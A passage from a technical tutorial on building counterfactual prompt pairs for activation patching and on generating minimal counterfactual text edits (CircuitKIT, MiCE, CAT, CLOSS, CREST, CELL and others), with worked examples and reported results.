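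The number of tokens matters because patching matches activations by position. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Eiffel" into three tokens, "Kremlin" into two, and no other words. "The Eiffel Tower is in" then has seven tokens and "The Kremlin is in" has five. The fifth token is "Tower" in the first prompt and "in" in the second, so copying the activation at position five from the first to the second would replace the activation for "in" with the one for "Tower". This would probably change the output, but because of the mismatched words rather than any information the model has stored about cities. A researcher who patches only at the last token can match the two last tokens by hand, but their activations also contain information about position, so they still differ in more than the landmark.

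Faster approximations to patching need the same alignment. Patching each connection between components separately takes at least one run of the model per connection, so many researchers estimate all the effects at once from gradients. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the estimate for the connection from a component *u* to a later component *v* as

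$$s(u \to v) = (a_u - a'_u)^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_v}$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the activations of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts, and *M* is the metric, usually the logit difference. The gradient, taken on the clean prompt, is the rate at which the metric changes with the input to *v*. Multiplying it by the difference in *u*'s activation estimates how much that difference affects the metric. The formula subtracts activations position by position, so if the corrupted prompt has one extra token, every subtraction after that token uses activations from words that don't correspond.

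### CircuitKIT's alignment and corruption strategies

CircuitKIT, a toolkit described by Seth and colleagues, builds pairs from a table. The user writes a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt and their answers, with placeholders for the table's columns. A row for the landmark template might contain "Eiffel Tower", "Paris", "Colosseum" and "Rome". The program fills in the placeholders row by row, converts the prompts to tokens and applies one of three alignment strategies. The default drops misaligned pairs. The second adds neutral tokens to the question part of the corrupted prompt, up to a boundary marker, so that everything after the marker lines up. Words between the edit and the padding may still be misaligned. The third leaves the pairs unchanged, which makes sense if the user has already matched their lengths.

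Seth and colleagues prefer to drop misaligned pairs because padding or cutting them can add spurious differences to the scores.

If the table has no corrupted prompts, CircuitKIT can generate them. Three of its strategies are meant to change the correct answer, and each can fail in an obvious way. The examples below are invented.

| Strategy | What it does | Intended result | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
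| Entity swap | Replaces a named person, place or similar with another of the same type | "The capital of France is" → "The capital of Italy is" | "The currency of France is" → "The currency of Italy is" (both use the euro) |
| Token swap | Replaces a content word with a single-token word of the same part of speech | "a brilliant film" → "a dreadful film" | "a brilliant film" → "a charming film" |
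| Role swap | Exchanges the subject and the object | "The dog chased the cat" → "The cat chased the dog" | "She praised him" → "Him praised she" |

The software can identify a country, an adjective or a grammatical subject, but it can't determine whether the answer depends on that word. Users of these strategies therefore have to confirm that the correct answer changed and then that the model's answer changed with it. CircuitKIT includes checks for both, among others. Role swaps have an advantage over the other two strategies because both sentences contain the same words, so a difference in output must come from word order.

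Two further strategies preserve the answer. A paraphrase rewords the prompt, and a distractor adds a plausible but irrelevant sentence. Researchers can use them to test whether a circuit already found still works on a reworded prompt. They don't help find a circuit, because if the model answers both prompts identically, there is no difference for a patch to restore. When a user supplies such a pair for circuit discovery, CircuitKIT warns the user or, in its stricter mode, stops with an error. A distractor also lengthens the prompt, so the filter would normally drop the pair.

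Some behaviours have no natural counterfactual prompt. CircuitKIT includes an instruction-following benchmark but doesn't offer circuit discovery on it, because no obvious second prompt makes a model stop complying while everything else stays the same. For data without corrupted prompts, the toolkit has two algorithms that need only clean ones. One, IBCircuit, learns which components it can switch off without harming the model's performance on the task.

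### Generating, corrupting and validating reasoning prompts

Templates can also isolate a single decision in a longer piece of reasoning. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) generate logic problems from facts such as "M is true" and rules such as "If M then N". The prompt contains several solved problems, and the model works through a new one in the same format. At each step it names a known fact, applies a rule and adds the conclusion to its list of known facts. In a preliminary test, four models were mostly uncertain at the tokens where they choose a fact, choose a rule, or either stop or add a second fact.

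The researchers then built pairs in a loop:

1. **Generate** a problem with solved examples and a worked solution.
2. **Corrupt** whatever the decision under study depends on.
3. **Validate** that both prompts have the same structure, and discard the pair if they don't.

The loop ends when it has enough pairs or has made ten times as many attempts as the number of pairs requested.

There are four kinds of corruption. In a pair of the first kind, O and M are both known, and the solution begins by applying Rule 2, "If O then U". The corrupted prompt changes this rule to "If P then U". Since P isn't known, the solution has to use Rule 5, "If M then N", instead. In a pair of the second kind, the conclusion N follows from V alone in the clean prompt but needs both V and B in the corrupted one, so after writing V the model should write a comma instead of a closing bracket. The third kind replaces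 a fact that the solution uses. The fourth keeps the facts and rules the same but changes the order in which the solved examples explore them, to find the components that pick up a search strategy from examples.

Nguyen and colleagues used the pairs in patching to find attention heads that matter for reasoning. When they disabled the chosen heads, about 3% of the total, the models' accuracy on individual reasoning steps fell almost to zero. Disabling a random 3% did far less damage. Disabling the chosen heads also sharply reduced accuracy on two existing logic benchmarks, so their role wasn't specific to the generated problems.

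However, the validation step compares only the structure of the prompts and doesn't check the model's predictions. On these problems, Llama-3.1-8B got about 50% of reasoning steps right and Qwen3-8B about 65%. In many pairs, the model may therefore not have favoured the correct token on the clean prompt, which leaves little correct behaviour for a patch to restore. Running the model on both prompts before keeping a pair would remove these cases.

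### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

For ordinary prose, the simplest approach is to ask the model under study to rewrite an input it has already answered so that its answer would be different. The result is a self-generated counterfactual. This method requires no gradients or other access to the model's internals, but it works only if the model can predict how it would respond to text it hasn't yet been given.

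It is easy to test whether such an edit flips the answer but much harder to test whether it is minimal, because nobody can check every possible edit of a paragraph to find the nearest one that works. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using datasets with few enough possible inputs to check them all. One dataset describes people by age and education, and the model predicts whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are only 1,920 possible inputs. In the other two datasets, each with four features, the model predicts whether a house costs more than $1.5 million or whether a patient has heart disease.

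The researchers turned every row into a short text and recorded each model's prediction, which gave them the model's complete decision boundary, the line between inputs that get different answers. They then asked the model to revise each input so that its prediction would change. In one prompt, they asked only for a revision. In another, they asked for the smallest revision that would work, explained how they would measure distance, and told the model to land just across its own boundary. They could look up whether each revision succeeded because they had already recorded a prediction for every input.

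They measured distance with Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results over the *p* features:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k) - \min(z_k)}$$

The excess distance is how much further the model went than it had to. If $z'$ is the model's revision and $z^*$ is the nearest input that flips the prediction, then

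$$\text{excess distance} = d(z, z') - d(z, z^*)$$

Suppose a model predicts a low income for a 30-year-old with a high-school diploma, and the smallest change that flips the prediction is to an associate's degree at the same age. The degree is four steps higher on an education scale with a range of 23, so the distance is (0 + 4/23) / 2 = 0.09. If the model's counterfactual is instead a 45-year-old with a master's degree, the distance is (15/79 + 6/23) / 2 = 0.23. The excess distance is 0.14, which is typical of the researchers' results on this dataset.

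Asking for a minimal edit made the edit much less likely to flip the prediction. On the income data, average validity (the flip rate) fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. The table gives averages over the seven models, and excess distance covers only revisions that flipped the prediction.

| Dataset | Validity, any revision | Excess distance | Validity, minimal revision | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
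| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

The small excess distances in the last column overstate how well the models do, because the average covers mostly easy cases. A small edit flips the prediction only if the original input was already close to the boundary. The models found an exact minimal counterfactual for only 14.9% of inputs when asked for one, and for 2.89% when not asked.

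An edit can be valid, meaning that it flips the prediction, and still reveal little about the model. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46% of its revisions were the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. This edit flips the prediction, but it would do the same for almost any model that predicts higher prices for bigger houses, whether the threshold was at 3,000 square feet or 9,000. It therefore reveals almost nothing about where o3's threshold is, and since all four features may have changed, it doesn't show which one mattered either. An edit that fails to flip the prediction is worse, because it leads the user to believe that a certain change would alter the decision when it wouldn't.

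Mayne and colleagues found that 91.4% of one model's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the original question, so unstable predictions weren't the cause. Arithmetic wasn't the whole problem either, since the reasoning models picked the nearest of four inputs at least 98% of the time and still failed at the main task. A more likely explanation came from 30 written reasoning traces by a version of DeepSeek-R1. It compared distances correctly but treated the boundary as belonging to some other model, and it never worked out what it would itself predict. Instructing it to do so raised validity only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

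These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. But training rarely rewards a model for predicting its own answers in a separate conversation, so the same caution applies to other models.

### Self-generated counterfactuals for ordinary text

A few months earlier, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven smaller models on six datasets, including film reviews, financial tweets and school mathematics. Validity varied far more than on Mayne and colleagues' small tables. For film reviews, it ranged from 42% to 99%, but the valid edits were large, at 42% to 80% of the length of the longer text. For the mathematics problems, validity was at most 13%.

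In one of those problems, a box holds two pounds of jelly beans. Adding brownies triples the weight, more jelly beans add two pounds, and gummy worms then double the total, which makes 16 pounds. A Llama model solved this correctly and was then asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed the first two pounds to three, which makes the correct answer 22. When the researchers gave it the revised problem, it answered 26. The edit was small and fluent, but neither the correct answer nor the model's own answer was 25.

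The researchers also found that results depend on whether the model answers the revised question in the original conversation or a fresh one. The original conversation, which includes the request for a revision, already contains the target answer. Mistral Small reached the target on 86% of its mathematics revisions in that setting, but on none in a fresh conversation. The 86% presumably reflects the target number in the conversation more than the revised problem, so researchers should always test an edit in a fresh conversation.

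Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tried to keep the edits small by asking the model which parts of the text had led to its answer and then telling it to change only those. The results were mixed, so a model's account of what it relied on is evidently not a dependable guide to what it should edit. On natural language inference, Gemma 2 27B's validity rose from 23% to 72% and its edit distance fell from 40% to 14%. On hypothetical decisions such as whether to grant a loan, Llama 3.3 70B's edit distance fell from 30% to 11%, but its validity also fell, from 90% to 47%.

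### Letting the classifier check each attempt

If a model can't predict whether an edit will work, we can test the edit and give the model the result. iFlip does this with two models. A language model writes the edit, and the classifier under study labels the edited text. In the main experiments, the classifier is a fine-tuned version of BERT, an older language model. If the classifier assigns the target label, the process stops. Otherwise, the language model writes another edit using feedback, which may be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced its prediction, or a written critique. These edits explain the classifier rather than the language model that wrote them, so they aren't self-explanations.

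The table compares a single direct request with iFlip using written critiques. Qwen3-32B is the editor for both. IMDb contains film reviews, AG News contains news articles sorted by topic, and SNLI is a natural language inference dataset. For SNLI, the editor can change either the premise or the hypothesis.

| Text | Flip rate | Cosine similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 68% → 98% | 0.900 → 0.878 | 36.0 → 33.0 |
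| AG News | 16% → 73% | 0.864 → 0.536 | 61.5 → 49.7 |
| SNLI premise | 45% → 60% | 0.901 → 0.895 | 38.7 → 68.2 |
| SNLI hypothesis | 52% → 75% | 0.918 → 0.906 | 36.0 → 47.2 |

The flip rate rises on every dataset, but the loss in edit quality varies widely, and on IMDb there is almost none. On AG News, similarity to the original text falls by much more than the overall average of 4.95%. Turning a sports article into a business article may require replacing most of its content, in which case no small edit exists. On SNLI, the edits stay close to the original but become less natural.

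Much of the improvement seems to come from having several attempts. If each attempt succeeded 30% of the time, independently of the others, five attempts would produce at least one flip for 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of inputs, even with no feedback. Wang, Wang and Feldhus tested this by removing the feedback but still retrying until the first success. On AG News, OLMo2-7B still flipped 74% of labels, compared with 31% for a single direct request. Pointing it to randomly chosen words gave 79%, compared with 74% for written critiques. Feedback helps on some datasets, but checking every attempt and stopping at the first success matters more. Without the early stop, later revisions sometimes undid a successful flip.

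This makes it attractive to use the simplest version of the method, which generates several edits, runs the studied model on each and keeps the smallest edit that flips the label. iFlip keeps the first edit that flips the label, which may not be the smallest.

### Showing the model edits that worked

In *FITCF*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) introduced FitCF, a method that does its checking before the main request. It starts from a weakness in FIZLE, an earlier method that asks a language model to name the important words in a text and then change them. For 64.5% of AG News articles, Llama3-8B named some words that weren't in the text. The researchers instead took the important words from a BERT classifier, using attribution methods that estimate each word's influence on the classifier's prediction. They call this first step ZeroCF.

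FitCF then builds a set of examples by grouping the dataset into clusters of similar texts, picking texts near the centre of each cluster and editing them with ZeroCF. It keeps only the edits that flip BERT's label. The final prompt shows the language model several of these examples (ten for AG News) along with the important words of the new text. The table gives AG News results for FIZLE, ZeroCF and FitCF, in that order, with LIME as the attribution method. Edit distance is counted in words and divided by the length of the original text.

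| Model | Flip rate | Perplexity | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 93.5% → 97.5% → 95.5% | 124 → 108 → 75 | 0.61 → 0.39 → 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49% → 56% → 56% | 53 → 64 → 57 | 1.14 → 0.84 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.5% → 23% → 45% | 84 → 73 → 62 | 0.22 → 0.71 → 0.35 |

The Llama result is the most useful for anyone who wants small edits. The flip rate hardly changed, but the edits shrank to less than a third of their previous size and became more fluent. The examples apparently showed the model how little it needed to change. Qwen2.5-72B flipped twice as many labels, though with larger edits than under FIZLE. With a different attribution method, its flip rate reached 77%, but the edit distance was 0.99, or almost one edit per word of the original.

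FitCF's edits are more predictable than the original articles, whose perplexity averages 95.7. Presumably the language models smooth out the clipped style of news summaries as they edit, which would lower perplexity but add changes unrelated to the label.

BERT is used to select which examples are good enough to show, but the reported flip rates come from the language model's own classification of its edits. A researcher who wants to explain a particular model should use that model both to select the examples and to measure the flip rates.

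### Choosing a route

Templates work well when the researcher can name the variable, such as the landmark, the logical operator or the rule, and when patching requires exact alignment. They can only test cues that someone has thought of. For example, a template that swaps adjectives in film reviews will not reveal that a classifier is reacting to exclamation marks.

Prompting a language model works better than templates for free text and for cues that nobody has suspected yet, provided that each edit is tested in a fresh run of the studied model. The resulting pairs are rarely ready for patching, because the rewritten sentence seldom has the same number of tokens as the original.

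A prompted edit can still be the starting point for a template. In the earlier example from iFlip, the classifier's label flipped when the edit changed a man making designs in the dirt outside to a man cleaning a carpet indoors. The researcher can restore the original sentence, change only "outside" to "inside" and run the classifier again. If the label still flips, changing the place was enough, and the two sentences probably align token for token. If it doesn't, the researcher can try changing the activity or the object next.

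## Searching for small edits with infilling models

Restoring a rewritten sentence's original words one at a time by hand, as in the example of the man and the carpet, is slow, but a program can do it. The program also needs a source of plausible replacement words, and many methods use an infilling model, a language model trained to fill gaps in a text based on the words on both sides. BERT fills each gap with one token, while T5 can insert several, so it can also lengthen or shorten the text.

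The usual recipe has five steps:

1. Choose the words that most influence the studied model's prediction.
2. Mask them, which means replacing them with gaps.
3. Fill the gaps with an infilling model, several times over.
4. Run the studied model on each filled text and keep those that change its prediction.
5. Shrink the edit for as long as the prediction stays changed.

### One headline, step by step

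*Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021) uses the headline "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says", which the classifier labelled science and technology. Replacing "technologies" with "jobs" changed the label to business, and so did replacing "time" with "investment". Those two flips are real, but the other fills and all the numbers in the table below are invented.

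Suppose the classifier favours science over business by 2 logits, so an output change above 2 flips the label. The search masks the three most influential words: "technologies", "time" and "researcher".

| Step | Words in the three gaps | Output change | Edited words | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | technologies, time, researcher | 0 | 0 | 4.2 | science |
| Mask | three gaps | – | 3 masked | – | – |
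| Fill and test | gadgets, energy, expert | 0.4 | 3 | 4.3 | science |
| Fill and test | jobs, investment, analyst | 4.6 | 3 | 4.9 | business |
| Restore "researcher" | jobs, investment, researcher | 3.9 | 2 | 4.8 | business |
| Restore "time" as well | jobs, time, researcher | 2.7 | 1 | 4.4 | business |
| Restore "technologies" instead | technologies, investment, researcher | 2.3 | 1 | 4.5 | business |

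The masked text has no output change or cross-entropy because it is only an intermediate form. Shrinking the successful fill from three words to one reduces the output change by 1.9 logits, but it removes the unnecessary "analyst" and makes the headline more natural.

Two edits remain, and neither can be smaller because each changes only one word. Chemmengath and colleagues find "jobs" more informative than "investment", because "investment" means much the same as "money" and would leave the headline about technologies.

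Restoring one word at a time takes few model runs, but it can stop too early. Suppose the label flips with all three changes and with "jobs" alone, but not with any two of the changes. Restoring any single word then undoes the flip, so the search keeps all three. Testing every smaller combination would avoid this, but the number of runs grows from 6 for three changed words to 1,022 for ten.

### MiCE

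This approach goes back to MiCE (Minimal Contrastive Editing), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2020. Researchers working on style transfer, which rewrites a text in another style, had already masked words and refilled them. Ross and colleagues used this technique to explain a classifier's predictions and added a search for small edits. Their classifiers are versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and stay fixed. A separate T5 model, the editor, writes the edits.

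They first train the editor on the classifier's own training texts. For each token in a text, they compute the gradient of the label's logit with respect to the token's embedding and sum the absolute values of its components. A large sum means that a small change to the embedding would move the logit a lot. They mask between 20% and 55% of the tokens, starting with those that have the largest sums, put the label in front of the text, and train the editor to restore the missing words. The editor thereby learns to fill the gaps with words that fit the label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a review.

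To edit a new text, they put the *target* label in front instead, by default the one that the classifier ranked second. The search then combines two procedures:

- **Binary search over the masked share.** The search begins in the middle of the range from 0% to 55%. If a fill produces the target label, it tries a smaller share, and otherwise a larger one. There are four levels, so the smallest share it can reach is about 3.4%, or 8 tokens of a 230-token review. The edit itself can be smaller, because the editor may put an original word back.
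- **Beam search over edited texts.** If no fill works, the search keeps the three edited texts to which the classifier gives the highest probability of the target label and edits them further, for up to three rounds.

A round that starts from three texts, with 15 fills at each of four levels, takes 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 fills and 180 classifier runs. Editing a film review took about 15 seconds on average.

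The table gives the flip rate, the normalised edit distance and the fluency ratio (ideally 1), in that order. Newsgroups contains online posts on six topics, and RACE contains multiple-choice questions about a passage, which the editor may change.

| Version | IMDb | Newsgroups | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100%, 0.173, 0.981 | 99.2%, 0.261, 0.968 | 91.5%, 0.331, 0.981 |
| Random masking in training | 100%, 0.257, 0.958 | 96.8%, 0.378, 0.928 | 79.9%, 0.440, 0.953 |
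| Untrained editor | 99.5%, 0.360, 0.960 | 94.1%, 0.418, 0.938 | – |

These results use the classifier's own predictions as training labels. Using the correct labels instead raised the flip rate on RACE to 94.5% and changed little else.

On IMDb, training the editor hardly affects whether the label flips, because a search with so many attempts nearly always finds an edit that flips it. But the edits are twice as large without training. Including the label in front of the text affects edit size just as much. When Ross and colleagues left it out during training, during editing or both, the edit distance rose from 0.173 to between 0.327 and 0.369.

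MiCE's edits are about as small as human edits. On 76 reviews that people had also edited, the average distance from the original was 0.149 for the human edits and 0.179 for MiCE's. But MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the people had changed. The human editors were trying to change the correct label, while MiCE only has to change the classifier's prediction. In one glowing review, changing the rating from "7/10" to "4/10" was enough to flip the prediction. Most readers would still call that review positive, so the edit is an adversarial example in the sense described earlier. It is also useful because it shows that the rating alone can change the classifier's prediction.

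A MiCE edit can still contain unnecessary changes. In a letter from RACE, the classifier's answer changed from "by train" to "on foot" after MiCE replaced "the train station" with "your home on foot". The same edit also changed "Our town is small" to "Our house is small", which looks unnecessary. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of an edit might be enough, and say they can't rule this out because of the computation the search would require. Restoring words one at a time at the end, as in the headline example, would remove many such changes and add few runs.

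### Starting from one word

Chemmengath and colleagues' method, CAT, works in the opposite direction, starting with small edits and making larger ones only when those fail. It masks one influential word, or inserts a mask beside one, and fills the mask with an ordinary BERT model, so it doesn't require training an editor. If no candidate flips the label, the search changes another word in the best candidates so far.

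CAT ranks candidates by a weighted sum of output change, fluency and edit distance, plus terms from a set of topic classifiers. These terms favour edits that clearly change a few topics, and the explanation lists those topics alongside the edited text.

On news headlines, CAT's average edit distance was 0.19 and MiCE's was 0.42, and both flipped every label. On natural language inference, the distances were 0.07 and 0.25. The comparison somewhat favours CAT, because CAT accepts any new label while MiCE has to reach a particular one. CAT also took about twice as long per edit, not counting the time to train MiCE's editor. Even so, the gap in edit distance is large enough to suggest that growing an edit from one word is the better default for short texts.

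### CLOSS

A search that changes the best single word first can fail when two changes work only together. Pope and Fern (2021) designed CLOSS, the method in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, to estimate such joint effects before choosing an edit.

CLOSS begins with the classifier's embeddings of the individual tokens. These are lists of numbers that can change by tiny amounts, so gradient descent can adjust them to move the classifier's prediction towards the target label. A penalty on the total change keeps most of the embeddings close to where they started. After each of 30 steps, a language-model output layer turns the altered embeddings back into word predictions, and CLOSS takes the best new token for every position, which gives 30 candidate substitutions per position.

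CLOSS then keeps only the most influential positions and estimates a Shapley value for each candidate there. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it measures how much a player adds to a team. Here the players are substitutions, and the worth *V* of a combination is the amount by which it raises the target label's probability. With combinations of a fixed size, the value of a substitution *s* is

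$$SV(s) = \text{average } V \text{ with } s \; - \; \text{average } V \text{ without } s$$

An invented example uses the review "A fun film with a clever plot" and three substitutions, tried two at a time. Changing "fun" to "dull" and "clever" to "stupid" raises the probability of a negative label by 0.7. Changing "fun" to "dull" and "film" to "movie" raises it by 0.2, and "stupid" with "movie" raises it by 0.1. A substitution's value is the average increase from the two pairs that include it, minus the increase from the pair that doesn't. The value of "dull" is therefore (0.7 + 0.2)/2 − 0.1 = 0.35, while "stupid" has a value of 0.2 and "movie" has a value of −0.55. The value of "movie" is negative because it takes the place of a more useful change, not because it makes the review more positive.

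Trying every combination would take too long, so CLOSS tries only a sample. With its default settings, it needs about 300 runs of the classifier, regardless of the text's length. A beam search then builds the edit from the substitutions with the highest values and stops as soon as the classifier's prediction flips.

On short film reviews with a RoBERTa classifier, CLOSS failed on 4.2% of inputs and changed 3.1% of the tokens in the rest. BERT-Attack, an infilling method without either of CLOSS's additions, failed on 6.3% and changed 4.4% of the tokens in the rest, but ran the classifier about half as many times. With a BERT classifier, CLOSS failed on 4.1% of inputs and BERT-Attack failed on 22.2%.

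When Pope and Fern ranked substitutions by gradients instead of Shapley values, failures on the RoBERTa classifier rose to 9.4% and the edits nearly doubled in size. Leaving out the embedding step raised failures to 7.3% but lowered perplexity from 72.4 to 63.3. The optimised embeddings don't correspond to any real text, so the words produced from them flip more labels but fit their sentences less well.

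CLOSS replaces tokens one for one, using the classifier's own vocabulary, so the two inputs stay aligned, which matters for patching. MiCE doesn't guarantee this alignment, since T5 can fill a gap with any number of tokens. But because of this restriction, CLOSS can't delete words and sometimes turns a telling phrase into a non-word instead.

### CREST and the cost of insisting on small edits

In *CREST*, Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) question whether a search should minimise the edit, claiming that optimising directly for this can make edits less valid, less fluent and less diverse. They tested this by running MiCE with its binary search and then with a fixed share of tokens masked.

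In their results, validity is the share of edits that a separate classifier gives the intended label, and perplexity is computed with GPT-2. Overlap measures how similar a method's outputs are to one another, so lower overlap means more diversity.

| Dataset | Masking in MiCE | Validity | Perplexity | Overlap | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | binary search | 72.1% | 76.7 | 73.8 | 0.20 |
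| IMDb | 30% | 76.8% | 79.4 | 49.6 | 0.39 |
| IMDb | 50% | 83.2% | 89.9 | 20.7 | 0.65 |
| SNLI | binary search | 76.2% | 63.9 | 42.2 | 0.35 |
| SNLI | 30% | 77.3% | 59.7 | 34.1 | 0.40 |
| SNLI | 50% | 84.5% | 68.3 | 24.3 | 0.52 |

Validity and diversity improve when the search stops minimising the size of the edit, but fluency mostly does not. On IMDb, perplexity rises with every increase in masking, and on SNLI it falls at 30% masking but rises again at 50%.

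The validity result also needs careful interpretation, because the model judging the edits isn't the one MiCE was editing against. A minimal edit moves an input just across one classifier's decision boundary, which may not be enough to cross another's, so some disagreement is expected. This disagreement is a drawback for someone who wants new training data with reliable labels, which is one of Treviso and colleagues' aims, but not for someone explaining a particular model.

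CREST replaces the gradients and the binary search with a rationaliser, a classifier that first selects a limited share of the words and then predicts from those alone. CREST masks the selected words, and a T5 editor fills them in once. When both methods masked half the tokens on IMDb, CREST's edits were as large as MiCE's, but validity was 93.2% compared with MiCE's 83.2%, and perplexity was 50.7 compared with 89.9. So for edits of a given size, validity and perplexity depend heavily on which words a method masks.

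CREST doesn't test its edits while generating them. When Treviso and colleagues added a test afterwards and discarded edits that didn't change their own classifier's label, validity at 30% masking rose from 75.8% to 86.4% on IMDb and from 75.5% to 96.4% on SNLI. The test takes little compute compared with MiCE's search, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### CELL and models that write text

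A chatbot's answer has no label to flip, and almost any change to a prompt will alter some words of the response. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, therefore let the user define what counts as a contrast. For a prompt *x* with response *y*, and an edited prompt *x′* with response *y′*, their methods look for

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x, y, y') \geq \delta$$

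The scoring function *g* measures how much the new response differs from the old one, and δ is the threshold for success. One choice of *g* uses a model of human preferences and gives higher scores to responses that people would like less. Another uses a natural language inference classifier and gives higher scores to responses that contradict the old one.

The explanation can only be as good as the scoring function. In one example, a user asks what tips poor people can give to rich people so they don't go broke, and the response recommends living below one's means and diversifying investments. Changing "give to rich people" to "share with other people" produces advice about budgeting and emergency funds. The inference classifier scored the two responses as contradictory, but most readers would find them compatible. The edit does show that the advice depends on the word "rich", but a scoring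 function for differences in topic would have described that dependence better.

Luss and colleagues offer two searches that mask pieces of the prompt and fill them in with T5. Neither needs access to the model's gradients. The myopic search, m-CELL, is based on CAT. It tries changing each piece in turn, keeps the change with the highest score and repeats this on the remaining pieces. For a prompt with *n* pieces, this can require *n*(*n* + 1)/2 responses from the model, or 210 for a twenty-word prompt in which each word is a piece.

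CELL has a fixed budget of responses, which it splits between making new changes to the original prompt and extending edits it has already tried. In each round, it repeatedly drops the weaker half of its candidates and tries more variations on the rest.

The table compares m-CELL and CELL on 500 short prompts about moral questions. The number of consecutive words in a piece varies by row, while the budget stays the same. Each entry gives m-CELL's result first, then CELL's.

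| Scoring function | Words per piece | Edit distance, Llama 3 8B | Flip rate, Llama 3 8B | Edit distance, Llama 3 70B | Flip rate, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 1 | 0.12, 0.16 | 85%, 89% | 0.13, 0.17 | 88%, 88% |
| Preference | 2 | 0.19, 0.21 | 90%, 95% | 0.17, 0.22 | 89%, 95% |
| Preference | 3 | 0.25, 0.29 | 88%, 95% | 0.24, 0.29 | 86%, 93% |
| Contradiction | 1 | 0.17, 0.19 | 56%, 58% | 0.16, 0.19 | 62%, 66% |
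| Contradiction | 2 | 0.25, 0.26 | 59%, 71% | 0.24, 0.25 | 66%, 79% |
| Contradiction | 3 | 0.34, 0.32 | 54%, 68% | 0.31, 0.32 | 63%, 78% |

Here a flip means that the score passed the threshold. With pieces of two or three words, CELL flips a larger share of prompts than m-CELL, by 5 to 15 percentage points, usually with slightly larger edits. With single words, the two methods are close. The scoring function matters more than the search, since it is much easier to get a less appealing answer than a contradictory one. Two-word pieces seem the best compromise, because three-word pieces make the edits larger without flipping more prompts.

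The budget reduces the number of responses most when there are many pieces. In earlier tests on Llama 2 13B with single-word pieces, m-CELL needed 25.3 responses on average and CELL needed 13.5. With three-word pieces, m-CELL needed fewer than CELL, 9.2 against 12.7. On long documents, the number of responses CELL used levelled off as length increased.

Both searches can produce false positives. A chatbot that samples its words at random can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the edit may not have caused some of the "contrasts". Scoring several responses to the unedited prompt would show how often this happens.

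The method is simpler for a prompt with a one-word answer. A researcher studying "The Eiffel Tower is in" could mask the landmark, use T5 to propose others, and score each candidate by how much it lowers the logit difference. Scoring a candidate would take one run of the model, without sampling a response or using a second model to judge it.

### What infilling guarantees about fluency

MiCE chooses each new token from the 30 to which its editor assigns the highest probability at that point. The editor also conditions on the words after the gap, so the new text should fit on both sides. This is an advantage over inserting arbitrary tokens, but only in how well the new text fits the surrounding words, as estimated by the editor.

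The estimate gets worse as more of the text is masked. T5's original training masked 15% of the tokens, while MiCE masks up to 55%, and Ross and colleagues report that heavily masked texts sometimes produced broken output. Masks can also split names. In an example from Treviso and colleagues, MiCE changed "Matthau, as Einstein, was wonderful" to "hau, as steinstein, is the worst part of the movie".

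A good fit around each gap also doesn't guarantee that the whole text is plausible. For example, "4/10" is an ordinary way to end a review, but few people would give that score in an enthusiastic one.

Automatic scores can hide these problems, especially when the scoring model is related to the editor. Ross and colleagues scored MiCE with the same T5 model they had built its editor from, and found edited film reviews slightly more predictable than the originals, with an edited-to-original loss ratio of 0.981. Treviso and colleagues used GPT-2 and measured a perplexity of 66.5 for the originals and 76.7 for MiCE's edits, roughly a 3% rise in cross-entropy. The two results aren't directly comparable because Treviso and colleagues used a smaller T5 as the editor.

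Text with low perplexity under an independent model doesn't always read naturally. Under GPT-2, CREST's half-masked film reviews had a perplexity of 50.7, lower and therefore better than the 72.9 of edits written by people. But human raters gave CREST's edits 3.4 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.4 for the human edits and 2.3 for MiCE's. Some of CREST's low perplexity probably comes from stock phrases, since one of its edits calls a film "not a good movie" and, soon after, "just a bad movie". On the short sentences of SNLI, all three scored at least 4.7. Only two people rated the texts, 50 from each dataset, but the contrast suggests that infilling is much more reliable for a sentence than for a long review.

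None of these scores measures how ordinary the edited text is for the model under study. CLOSS comes closest because it predicts words using the classifier's own layers, but it makes those predictions from altered embeddings. If the studied model is a language model, its cross-entropy on the edited text is the most direct test. Pairs used for patching also need their tokens recounted with the studied model's tokenizer, since a single word from T5 may be three tokens for that model.

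## Searching token by token with gradients

An infilling model proposes words that fit a gap, and a search then tests which of them change the output. Gradient methods instead start by predicting which tokens would change the output, using the studied model's gradients, and they need a separate penalty to keep the text fluent. They also require access to the model's weights, so they don't work on a model that a researcher can only prompt.

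### Why gradient descent doesn't work directly on text

Gradient descent improves an input through many small steps. In an image, a step might make each pixel slightly brighter or darker, and the result is still an image. Text can't be changed this gradually, because there is no token one per cent of the way from "Paris" to "Rome".

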